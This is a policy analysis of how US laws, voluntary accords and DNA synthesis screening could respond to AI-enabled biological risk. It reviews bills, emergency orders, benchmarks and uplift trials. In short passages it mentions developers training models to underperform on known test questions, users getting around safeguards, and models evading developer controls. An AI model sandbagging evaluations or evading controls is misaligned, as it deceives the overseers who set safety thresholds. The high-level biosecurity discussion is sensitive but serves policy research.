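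S. 2938 would leave a large gap in its coverage of biology if Congress took no further action. If the Department of Energy learned that a protein model trained with 10²⁴ operations was dangerous, it could propose a definition that covered the model, but the developer could ignore the testing programme until both chambers and the president approved the change. The bill sets no deadline for a vote. The advantage of this procedure is that elected legislators make the major decision about who is regulated, and a secretary who disliked the programme could not quietly narrow it.

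A time limit would preserve most of that control and remove much of the delay. The new definition could take effect at once but lapse after, say, 180 days unless Congress approved it. Similarly, section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the president impose certain import surcharges for up to 150 days, after which only an act of Congress can extend them. Congress could also adopt rules requiring a fast vote on the new definition, although each chamber could change its own rules later.

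### From a finding to an action

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of form matters. On 1 March 2027, an auditor finds that a chatbot already on sale gives novices significant help with known biological weapons, and that its safeguards don't reliably prevent this. The table lists when various laws and bills would produce a result, under generous assumptions about each.

The last column gives a sense of how far AI might move in the meantime. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. After m months, it has grown by a factor of:

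2^(m/3.6)

That is about 10 after a year and 32 after 18 months. It is not a measure of biological capability.

| Step | Date | Days after the finding | Growth in software time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order, if the *FRONTIER Act* were already law | 5 March 2027 | 4 | 3% |
| Incident report under California's 15-day rule | 16 March 2027 | 15 | 10% |
| California's next yearly incident report | 1 January 2028 | 306 | 7-fold |
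| First plan under S. 2938, if enacted on the day of the finding | 24 February 2028 | 360 | 10-fold |
| SAFE AI Act duties begin, if enacted that day with an assumed 18-month start | 1 September 2028 | 550 | 32-fold |

Several of these rows are more favorable than reality would be. California's 15-day rule probably wouldn't cover a test result with no injuries, so the finding might never reach the state's yearly report either. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month start is only an illustration. Congress would not pass a major law on the day of a finding.

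Congress would still have to act on the plan under S. 2938 after day 360. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a paper supporting the bill from the AI safety research institute MIRI, argues that the plan would give Congress the impetus it needs. It might, but the model that prompted the finding could be several generations old by then. If the bill had become law years earlier, the finding would go into the next yearly update, which could be almost a year away.

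The emergency order is the only step in the table that would change what the chatbot could do in March. It would work like this:

1. By 4 March, the auditor has to refer the danger to the secretary of commerce, because the bill allows 72 hours.
2. On 5 March, the secretary issues a provisional order. It can rest on a preliminary judgment, but the company must first get a chance to fix the problem and be heard unless the danger is too urgent.
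3. By 8 March, four congressional committees receive a copy and the reasons for it.
4. By 15 March, the company can ask for a hearing. If it waits until the last day, the secretary has until 14 April to decide.
5. By 19 April, the provisional order lapses. If everyone has used all the time allowed, the secretary has only about five days after the decision to issue a final order.
6. A final order issued on 16 April lasts until 15 July. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that point.

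So the committees would hear about the danger within a week and have a specific decision to examine. They would not have to act, but they would know the order was due to expire and could hold a hearing before then.

The fast route is narrow. The auditor's duty to refer a danger applies only to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The secretary could act against a smaller developer, but there might be no licensed auditor examining its models. The secretary could not use this power against a specialised protein model, because the bill covers only general-purpose models above 10²⁶ operations. If the auditor had found the same capability but the safeguards worked, there would probably be no imminent risk and therefore no order. That is reasonable for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but risky if the company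 plans to publish the weights next month.

### Thresholds that fail

A trigger can do harm if its threshold is too high. In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

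Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft is much weaker than the *FRONTIER Act* and arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Anthropic calls its proposals sensible policies that it has advocated since June. For biology, the problem is the word "imminent" rather than the number of deaths, since almost any serious biological attack could exceed 50 casualties. Months could pass between someone getting help from a model and anyone falling ill, and for most of that time the government might struggle to show that a catastrophe was close.

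The *FRONTIER Act* also uses the word "imminent", though it defines an imminent risk as "present or impending", which might be a little broader. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from another 90-minute ultimatum, but if the secretary could not meet the standard, the government would have no other power to restrict a model on those grounds. At a hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Anthropic and OpenAI set themselves a stricter test in 2025, when they added safeguards because they could not rule the danger out. A law could combine the two by requiring extra safeguards when a developer can't rule out a dangerous capability, and allowing suspension only when the government has stronger evidence.

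Gaming is harder to prevent, especially if the developer runs the test. The developer can train a model to do badly on known questions, or describe a threshold so vaguely that no result clearly crosses it. Keeping the questions secret and having outsiders run the tests would help. A developer could also avoid testing whether its model crosses the threshold. S. 2938 addresses this well by banning deployment by developers that refuse testing, and other laws could do something similar by treating a missing test result as if the threshold had been crossed.

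Even honest testers can miss that a model has crossed a threshold. SecureBio combines several biological tests into one index, and some newer models score lower on it than older models in the same family because the newer models' safeguards block the questions. Someone who got around those safeguards might still have access to a more capable model. A rule triggered only by scores measured with safeguards on could therefore fail to take effect as the danger grew.

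A trigger could also go off often when nothing is wrong. If 5 of every 100 new models cross a threshold, a test that catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones would flag about 14 models, roughly two-thirds of them wrongly. A law that withdrew every flagged model from sale would soon lose support, and vaccine researchers would lose useful tools for no reason.

A confirmation step greatly reduces false alarms. If testers ran a second, independent test with the same error rates on only the flagged models, about five would remain flagged, one of them harmless. Panjabi's team did something similar when it checked the Cambodian alert against emergency room data. However, testers would also miss more of the dangerous models, 19% in this example compared with 10% after a single test. The second test has to differ substantially from the first, since a tester who reuses the first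 tester's questions will mostly repeat the first tester's mistakes.

The law can reduce the harm from a mistaken restriction by acting in two stages. A first alarm would bring a limited, temporary restriction, and a confirmed finding would bring a longer one. The *FRONTIER Act* roughly follows this pattern, with a provisional order of up to 45 days and then a final order of 90 days. Expiry dates limit the harm because a restriction ends unless someone can still justify it. They don't help once a model's weights are published, so a trigger that covers weights has to work before release.

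Legislators can also use several indicators, which makes a trigger harder to game and less likely to miss something. Test scores, studies of novices, patterns of misuse in company records and suspicious DNA orders come from different sources, so a developer that could influence one would struggle to influence the rest. Suspending a model on any one indicator would cause more false alarms, but requiring all of them might delay action until after someone had ordered the DNA. A sensible compromise would let one indicator start an investigation with a deadline and require two for a restriction. This approach would still depend on DNA suppliers checking their orders and telling the government what they found.

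## The case for voluntary agreements and controls on DNA synthesis

Some people think Congress should not create a new body to assess AI and biological risk. Some of them argue that the risk is too uncertain to justify binding rules, which would slow useful work, and that companies can update voluntary commitments much faster than Congress can amend a law. Others take the risk seriously but would monitor DNA suppliers and laboratories instead of AI models, because nobody can start an outbreak with a computer alone.

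### The White House accord

The main voluntary agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). "Super intelligence" here is just President Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The terms fit on one page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

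1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover biosecurity, chemical threats and cybersecurity.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

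The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The six signatories had already adopted several of the practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

AI companies had already promised outside scrutiny of biological risk in 2023, when seven of them told the Biden White House that they would carry out security testing, partly by independent experts, for major risks including biosecurity. O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that some of those commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The 2026 accord adds the board committee and the internal checking team, and the December timetable adds dates, but each company still chooses its own auditor.

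Each company also decides what counts as dangerous, because the accord sets no threshold for biological capability. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

One company might restrict any model that could help a science undergraduate make a known weapon, while another restricts only models that could replace a world-leading specialist. The first company could then restrict a model that the second would not. An auditor could accurately report that both companies' controls worked as designed and give both a good report, but a legislator could not tell from the audits which company was taking more risk.

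The accord has no stated penalty for companies that ignore it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". A company could give some of its promises legal force by writing them into the safety framework that California enforces under SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive their customers, but it would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust".

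Congress would learn very little from the accord as it stands. The audit reports go to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government. If an auditor found that a chatbot's biological safeguards were failing, the directors would be told, but legislators would find out only if the company chose to tell them or a congressional committee asked the right question. The accord also does little about biological AI tools because it is addressed to companies with frontier models, so a university laboratory that trains a model on viral proteins has made no commitments under it.

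### Why the administration prefers voluntary terms

The administration's main argument is about competition with China. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), citing Politico and other outlets, reported that the Trump adviser David Sacks had warned the president that the planned executive order on testing models would slow innovation and hurt the United States in the AI race. Sacks also wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

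Trump also argued that the industry can police itself. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he thinks will surpass the Industrial Revolution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The best evidence for this approach is its speed. The companies signed the accord on the same day that Senate talks on AI safety stalled and a single senator blocked Mark Warner's bill. They then agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, about three months after signing, whereas Illinois won't require audits until 2028. Members can also revise a voluntary agreement as soon as they learn something new. If researchers found a much better test of biological uplift next spring, six companies could adopt it at their next meeting, while a test written into a statute might stay there for years.

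However, companies can weaken voluntary terms just as quickly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise about pausing training. A voluntary agreement also does not bind competitors that refuse to sign, and it does little to change the behavior of a company that signs and then does the minimum.

The argument about China is also stronger against some rules than others. A compulsory 90-day wait before every release would slow American companies. Sending Congress a copy of an audit the company had already paid for would take an afternoon, or perhaps a few weeks if lawyers had to remove trade secrets and hazardous details. Opponents of regulation could accept this requirement without giving up their main objection.

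Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same phrase, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Sacks, by contrast, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that the job was done.

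### Watching the DNA supplier

The administration has been more willing to impose conditions on biology. Just over five weeks after the accord, it announced that federally funded scientists would have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers.

Supporters of this approach focus on the physical stages of an attack, especially obtaining materials. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which build it to match a sequence the customer sends. These companies see the sequence before the customer receives the DNA, and there are far fewer of them than people with access to a chatbot. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, calls synthetic DNA and similar molecules an outstanding "chokepoint" for governing biotechnology.

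Synthesis screening means checking both the customer and the order. In outline, it works like this:

1. The supplier confirms who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to buy.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If the software finds a worrying match, a specialist examines it and may ask the customer to explain the work.
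4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, and may tell the authorities.

Most orders that the screening software flags are innocent. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need part of a dangerous virus and can usually show why. Checking the customer therefore matters as much as the software, because the same order could be routine from a government laboratory and alarming from a stranger with no laboratory.

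Monrad and colleagues set four goals for 2030. They want more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory) to screen orders and customers. They also want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily. The fourth goal is to keep it hard for an attacker to tell which providers might let an order through.

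The last goal complicates public reporting. A list of suppliers that failed a test would be very useful to both a congressional committee and an attacker. It would be safer to publish totals for the whole industry and give the names only to officials who can act on the failures.

### The two policies of 2026

The White House released its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which covers DNA and RNA, on 5 November 2026. Federally funded researchers who make or work with synthetic sequences must now buy them, and benchtop synthesisers, from government-approved suppliers, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*. The suppliers must verify customers' identities and screen their orders. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should take effect in October 2027.

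The policy requires recipients of federal money to buy from approved suppliers. Privately funded companies and private individuals can still buy from suppliers that do no screening. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told *Science* that he hoped the policy would push suppliers to screen everyone. That is plausible, because a supplier that wants university customers needs government approval, and running one process for all orders may be simpler than running two. But a supplier with few federally funded customers would have little reason to seek approval.

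Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that rules on who can sell to the US market could spread screening to other countries without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would want to keep their American customers. She also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

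Much of the work of carrying out and enforcing the policy falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but warned that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Wang reports that the government gave NIST the job without enough funding.

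NIST will now both oversee DNA screening and house the government's main testers of AI models. It could compare the two groups' findings, for instance by checking whether screening software recognises the kinds of sequence that the newest biological tools can design. Congress would probably have to request and fund this comparison.

The July 2026 policy on high-risk life sciences research also focuses on physical work. Under it, a scientist could generally train a model that designs new viral proteins without needing permission. The question of permission would arise only if the scientist planned to make one of the dangerous agents the policy covers.

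The case for drawing the line there is fairly strong. Computational biology is common, mostly beneficial and very hard to police, and a design can't infect anyone while it stays on a computer. But people can copy a design or a model, so someone who plans to build the agent may be in another country and have no connection to the scientist who did the computer work. Congress would also learn little from the policy about how good design tools were becoming, because researchers don't have to report work that the policy doesn't cover.

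Executive policies can also be slow. In May 2025, a Trump executive order on biological research gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the government's previous screening framework, but the national policy came out 18 months after the order.

### Bills to make screening compulsory

Congress could require suppliers to screen every customer. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI argues that the executive branch has designed a workable system for federally funded science, and that Congress can cover everyone else with legislative text that already exists.

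Legislators have been trying for several years to regulate DNA synthesis. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act in July 2023, alongside Markey's bill on AI and biological risk assessment, but it did not advance. In the present Congress, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have proposed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to write rules requiring suppliers to screen orders and customers. Like the AI bills, it will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January.

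OpenAI endorsed compulsory screening in September 2026. The company has an interest in rules that place the duty on somebody else, so its support is not strong evidence that screening would be enough. Still, an AI developer is well placed to know that its own safeguards sometimes fail, and a check by the DNA supplier would limit the damage when they do.

The companies that would have to screen orders also seem to want a legal requirement. Hopkins cites industry support and national security concerns in both parties among the reasons the idea of screening requirements in law has gained momentum. A supplier that screens carefully has to pay specialists and sometimes turn away business, while a competitor that doesn't screen can charge less. A law would remove that advantage. Hopkins also warns about gridlock in Congress and regulatory capture, in which regulated companies gain too much influence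 over the rules.

Screening is therefore a rare proposal that both parties and the industry already support. If Congress can't pass it, broader laws on AI and biology will probably be even harder to pass.

### What suspicious orders could tell Congress

DNA suppliers could give legislators evidence that AI companies don't have, because they see when someone tries to buy material. An AI developer sees the questions people ask but may never learn whether they acted on the answers. One of the warning signs Panjabi proposed, an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, works only if a supplier notices the order and reports it.

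Nobody has a clear duty to collect this evidence for Congress. Federal guidance has long encouraged suppliers to contact the FBI about suspicious orders, but it is not binding. The duties Wang describes in the November policy are to verify customers and screen sequences, and a supplier could do both without telling the government what it found. No federal statute requires an agency to add up suspicious orders from all suppliers and report the total to Congress.

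Congress could fix this with a short clause in a screening law. A useful yearly report would give:

- the number of orders that suppliers screened, and the number that needed a specialist's review
- the number that suppliers refused or reported to the authorities, with broad reasons
- how many of those sequences appeared to come from AI design tools, where suppliers could tell
- the results of test orders that the government had placed to check suppliers' performance

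Even good figures would need careful reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers screen 500,000 orders in a year. Their software flags 5,000, and specialists clear all but six. If ten orders remain suspicious the next year, the increase could easily be chance. It could also mean that suppliers sold more DNA or improved their software. Knowing the total number of orders and any changes in screening method would help a legislator rule out some of these explanations, but not all.

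The suppliers would also rarely know whether AI had helped. A customer doesn't have to explain where a sequence came from, and an expert could have designed it with ordinary software. To link suspicious orders to AI, someone would have to compare suppliers' records with AI developers' records of misuse. No American body is required to do this, and the comparison would raise serious privacy questions, since nearly all the people in both sets of records are doing legitimate work.

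Test orders would probably be the most informative part of the report, because they don't depend on real attackers, who are rare and may never appear in the figures. If suppliers caught 92% of test orders one year and 75% the next, Congress would know that the control had weakened. AI might be the reason, because screening software works mainly by recognising known threats, and AI tools can design new ones.

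### A control that needs no forecast

Supporters of screening have a good argument against waiting for better assessments. Suppliers can refuse dangerous orders today, while experts may argue for years about how much AI helps novices. Screening would reduce the risk whether people relied on AI, textbooks or their own expertise, so it would be worth having even if AI progress stopped.

The multiplication from the first section shows how much this could matter. In that example, AI raised the chance at two of five stages from 50% to 80%, which lifted an attacker's overall chance from about 3% to 8%. Now suppose that screening cuts the chance of obtaining the material, one of the other three stages, from 50% to 10%:

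0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.016

The attack's overall chance of success falls to 1.6%, about half of what it was before AI helped. Screening cuts that chance to a fifth whatever the chances at the other stages, so nobody had to predict what AI would do.

These numbers are invented, and 10% is probably optimistic. The calculation also assumes that AI doesn't help with the stage that screening protects. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and would spend more on vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for natural or deliberate pandemics. Those preparations don't require a forecast of AI progress either.

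The stronger objection is that the risk could still rise after screening had cut it fivefold. If AI eventually made success at the other four stages certain, the attacker's overall chance of success would be 10% even with screening, more than three times what it was at the start. A legislature could require screening without waiting for an assessment, but it would still need to know whether and how quickly AI was making the other stages easier to judge when screening was no longer enough.

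## Whether progress toward biological risk can be measured

Researchers mostly use three instruments to tell whether AI is making a biological attack easier. Benchmarks are sets of questions or tasks given to a model. Uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Indices rate biological AI tools by their potential for misuse.

None of these measurements shows how likely an attack is. Biological attacks are so rare that the historical record can't show whether AI is making them more likely. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, sorts the evidence into four tiers: arguments from first principles, evaluations of models, uplift studies with real people, and an actual incident. Legislators would find an incident the most convincing, but it would come too late.

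### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. For each question, test-takers must pick out all the true statements from a list, which makes guessing nearly useless. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI or their colleagues, but they scored only about 22%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts on this test.

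That was a useful warning, but a benchmark stops being useful for this once every new model gets nearly everything right. It is then "saturated" and no longer separates a better model from a worse one.

To find out how far this has gone in biology, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, used item response theory. This is a method for estimating the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task together. In a simple version, a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty b with probability:

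P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Suppose an old model has an ability of 2 and a new one has an ability of 3. On an easy task with a difficulty of −2, their chances of success are 98% and 99%, so the task is almost useless for telling which is better. On a hard task with a difficulty of 2.5, their chances are 38% and 62%.

Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are no longer informative, but that a harder set still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, at least in theory, relevant to real-world risks. A legislator who sees only average scores could easily miss this. For example, a test might have 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. If a model already gets every easy question right and improves from 4 to 10 correct answers on the hard ones, its score on the hard questions rises from 20% to 50%, but its average over the whole test rises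 only from 84% to 90%.

Researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. For *LabBench* (a different test from the LAB-Bench that the American institute used in 2024), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks. OpenAI was concerned that older tests may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results because they use charts and images selected for scientific papers.

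Whether a model outperforms experts also depends on which expert score researchers compare it with. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results from a multiple-choice test on troubleshooting and on knowledge that is hard to find outside the field. Every model scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%.

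The research group Epoch AI found that publicly described biorisk benchmarks had all saturated quickly, including those whose designers tried hard to capture practical laboratory skills. Developers often disclose so little about their other tests that outsiders can't know what those tests measure. Epoch AI doubts that security concerns fully explain the lack of detail.

Even a perfect benchmark does not measure what a user can do with a model. A model may be able to answer a question that a novice would never think to ask, and the novice may not be able to act on the answer.

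### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI was beating experts on biology benchmarks, but nobody knew whether a novice could use it to do laboratory work that they couldn't otherwise do. The largest laboratory trial so far was meant to find out, according to a post for METR (2026) by one of the people behind it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received no technical instruction.

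The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

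AI appeared to help more with the less demanding outcomes. People who had it did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, though even this fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

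Participants with access to AI rated it less helpful at the end than in the second week, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately 57 novices completed biology tasks from eight benchmarks. The novices worked at a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten had non-science backgrounds and alternated between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and some programming experience, and each worked either with or without AI, usually on one task.

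AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's abstract and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* both overstate the result by describing it as 4.16 times more accurate.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts without it. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

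### Why the results differ

A model can often do a whole digital task, leaving the user only to pass on the answer, but in a laboratory somebody still has to handle the cells, and a small mistake can ruin a week's work. Zhang and colleagues also found one digital task where AI made no clear difference. They had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and people without AI scored 58%, compared with 53% for people with it. This suggests that much of AI's value in their study came from helping people find the right knowledge, which in this task the paper already gave them.

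The outcomes also differ. Hong and colleagues counted only people who succeeded at three difficult tasks, so a few individuals could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

The AI models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records. They looked at how participants chose materials for the DNA assembly task, a step done entirely on a computer. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of those requests as correct, but many people had asked for several options at once. Only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

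Among people with a workable plan, the success rate in the laboratory could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had chosen correctly. The people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory even with good ones, so 41% is an upper estimate. But some failures that looked like a lack of laboratory skill were planning errors, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that led to them. A new trial with current models could well find more uplift.

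### How many people a trial needs

Hong's trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and researchers want to know whether AI raises this to 10%. The number of people they need in each group is approximately:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, in a test that looks for harm as well as benefit. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With success rates of 5% and 10%:

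n = [0.730 + 0.312]² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 435

So the trial needs about 870 people in total, and Hong and colleagues had less than a fifth of that. With groups of their size, a trial has 80% power only if AI raises success from 5% to about 20%. They tested only for a benefit, which reduces the requirement to about 340 people in each group, still more than four times the size of their groups.

The study's size was reasonable for the success rates the researchers expected, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. A doubling is much easier to detect when more people succeed to begin with. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes only 82 people in each group. But the tasks turned out to be much harder for novices than the pilot tests and expert advice had suggested.

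Zhang and colleagues could detect an effect with far fewer participants because the effect was larger and some of their participants answered many questions.

A null result can rule out large effects. The upper end of Hong's confidence interval is a 2.62-fold increase, so mid-2025 models are very unlikely to have multiplied these novices' success by five. A doubling is still possible and could matter a lot. If 1,000 people attempted the work, a rise from 5% to 10% would mean 50 more successes. When a report describes "no significant difference", a legislator should ask for the confidence interval before concluding that AI made no difference.

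A larger trial would be expensive. Each of Hong's participants could spend 156 hours in the laboratory. With the same allowance, a trial of 870 people could take about 136,000 laboratory hours. Götting estimates that a well-powered uplift study costs millions, and says its results go out of date as soon as the next model is released.

More funding would not solve every problem with these studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, describes how people in a control group can still use AI through search engines, at home after a session, or by talking to participants who have it. This makes AI look less useful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices, and only four people in the internet group reported occasional use. Incentives can also strongly affect performance. Hong's participants received an hourly wage and a completion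 bonus, which may not motivate people in the same way as a cause they are willing to kill for.

Some researchers think statistical power is the wrong goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, recommended describing in detail how AI changes people's behaviour, because regulators were not yet using uplift studies to make yes-or-no decisions. The joint SecureBio and RAND analysis supports this approach, since the notebooks and chat records revealed the bad advice. But a law with a capability trigger requires a yes-or-no decision, and a description of ten people's behaviour is unlikely to settle the matter if a company challenges it.

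Laboratory trials have also concentrated on novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Both groups start with a much better chance of success than an undergraduate. SecureBio tested pre-release models and concluded that their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. Trials of novices cannot show whether that concern is justified, and a legislature worried about novel weapons most needs evidence about experts.

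### Ratings of biological tools

An index rates the tools themselves. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 state-of-the-art biological AI tools for dangerous capabilities. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that they rated 13 tools (the 23% mentioned in the first section) "Red", for high concern, and 15 "Amber", for case-by-case follow-up. They considered how mature and available each tool was, as well as how someone could misuse it.

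Legislators can use an index like this to decide which tools need attention. Many biological tools classify or interpret data and do little to help anyone make a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum also concentrates on tools that contribute to design, engineering and experimental planning. A funding agency could attach conditions only to the few tools that raised concern.

However, the ratings go out of date as new tools appear. The index team counted more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static. It is developing an observatory that would eventually search for new tools automatically and issue early warnings. The public would see summaries, while trusted government users would get the detailed assessments.

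AI agents could also make existing tools riskier by helping people run them. Many of the tools have no simple interface, and users have to prepare data, choose settings and fix errors. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) ran a two-part test of agents built on seven frontier models.

In the first part, the agents had to choose a suitable tool for a job. Many scored about 80% when the questions named a function, such as designing a protein, but all of them did worse when the questions described a biological design goal in context. In the second part, the agents had to operate two tools that the index had marked as high priority, one of which was ESM3. They sometimes succeeded, but most couldn't do so consistently. Many failures came from mishandling data or errors in working autonomously. Extra biological detail in the instructions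 didn't reliably help, so even a user with deep biological knowledge may struggle to predict what instructions an agent needs.

Lee and colleagues did no laboratory work and didn't check whether the proteins the agents designed would function. The leading commercial models also refused many requests, particularly those involving viral proteins. Refusals can hide a model's ability, so anyone comparing results from two years would need to know how many requests the models refused in each year.

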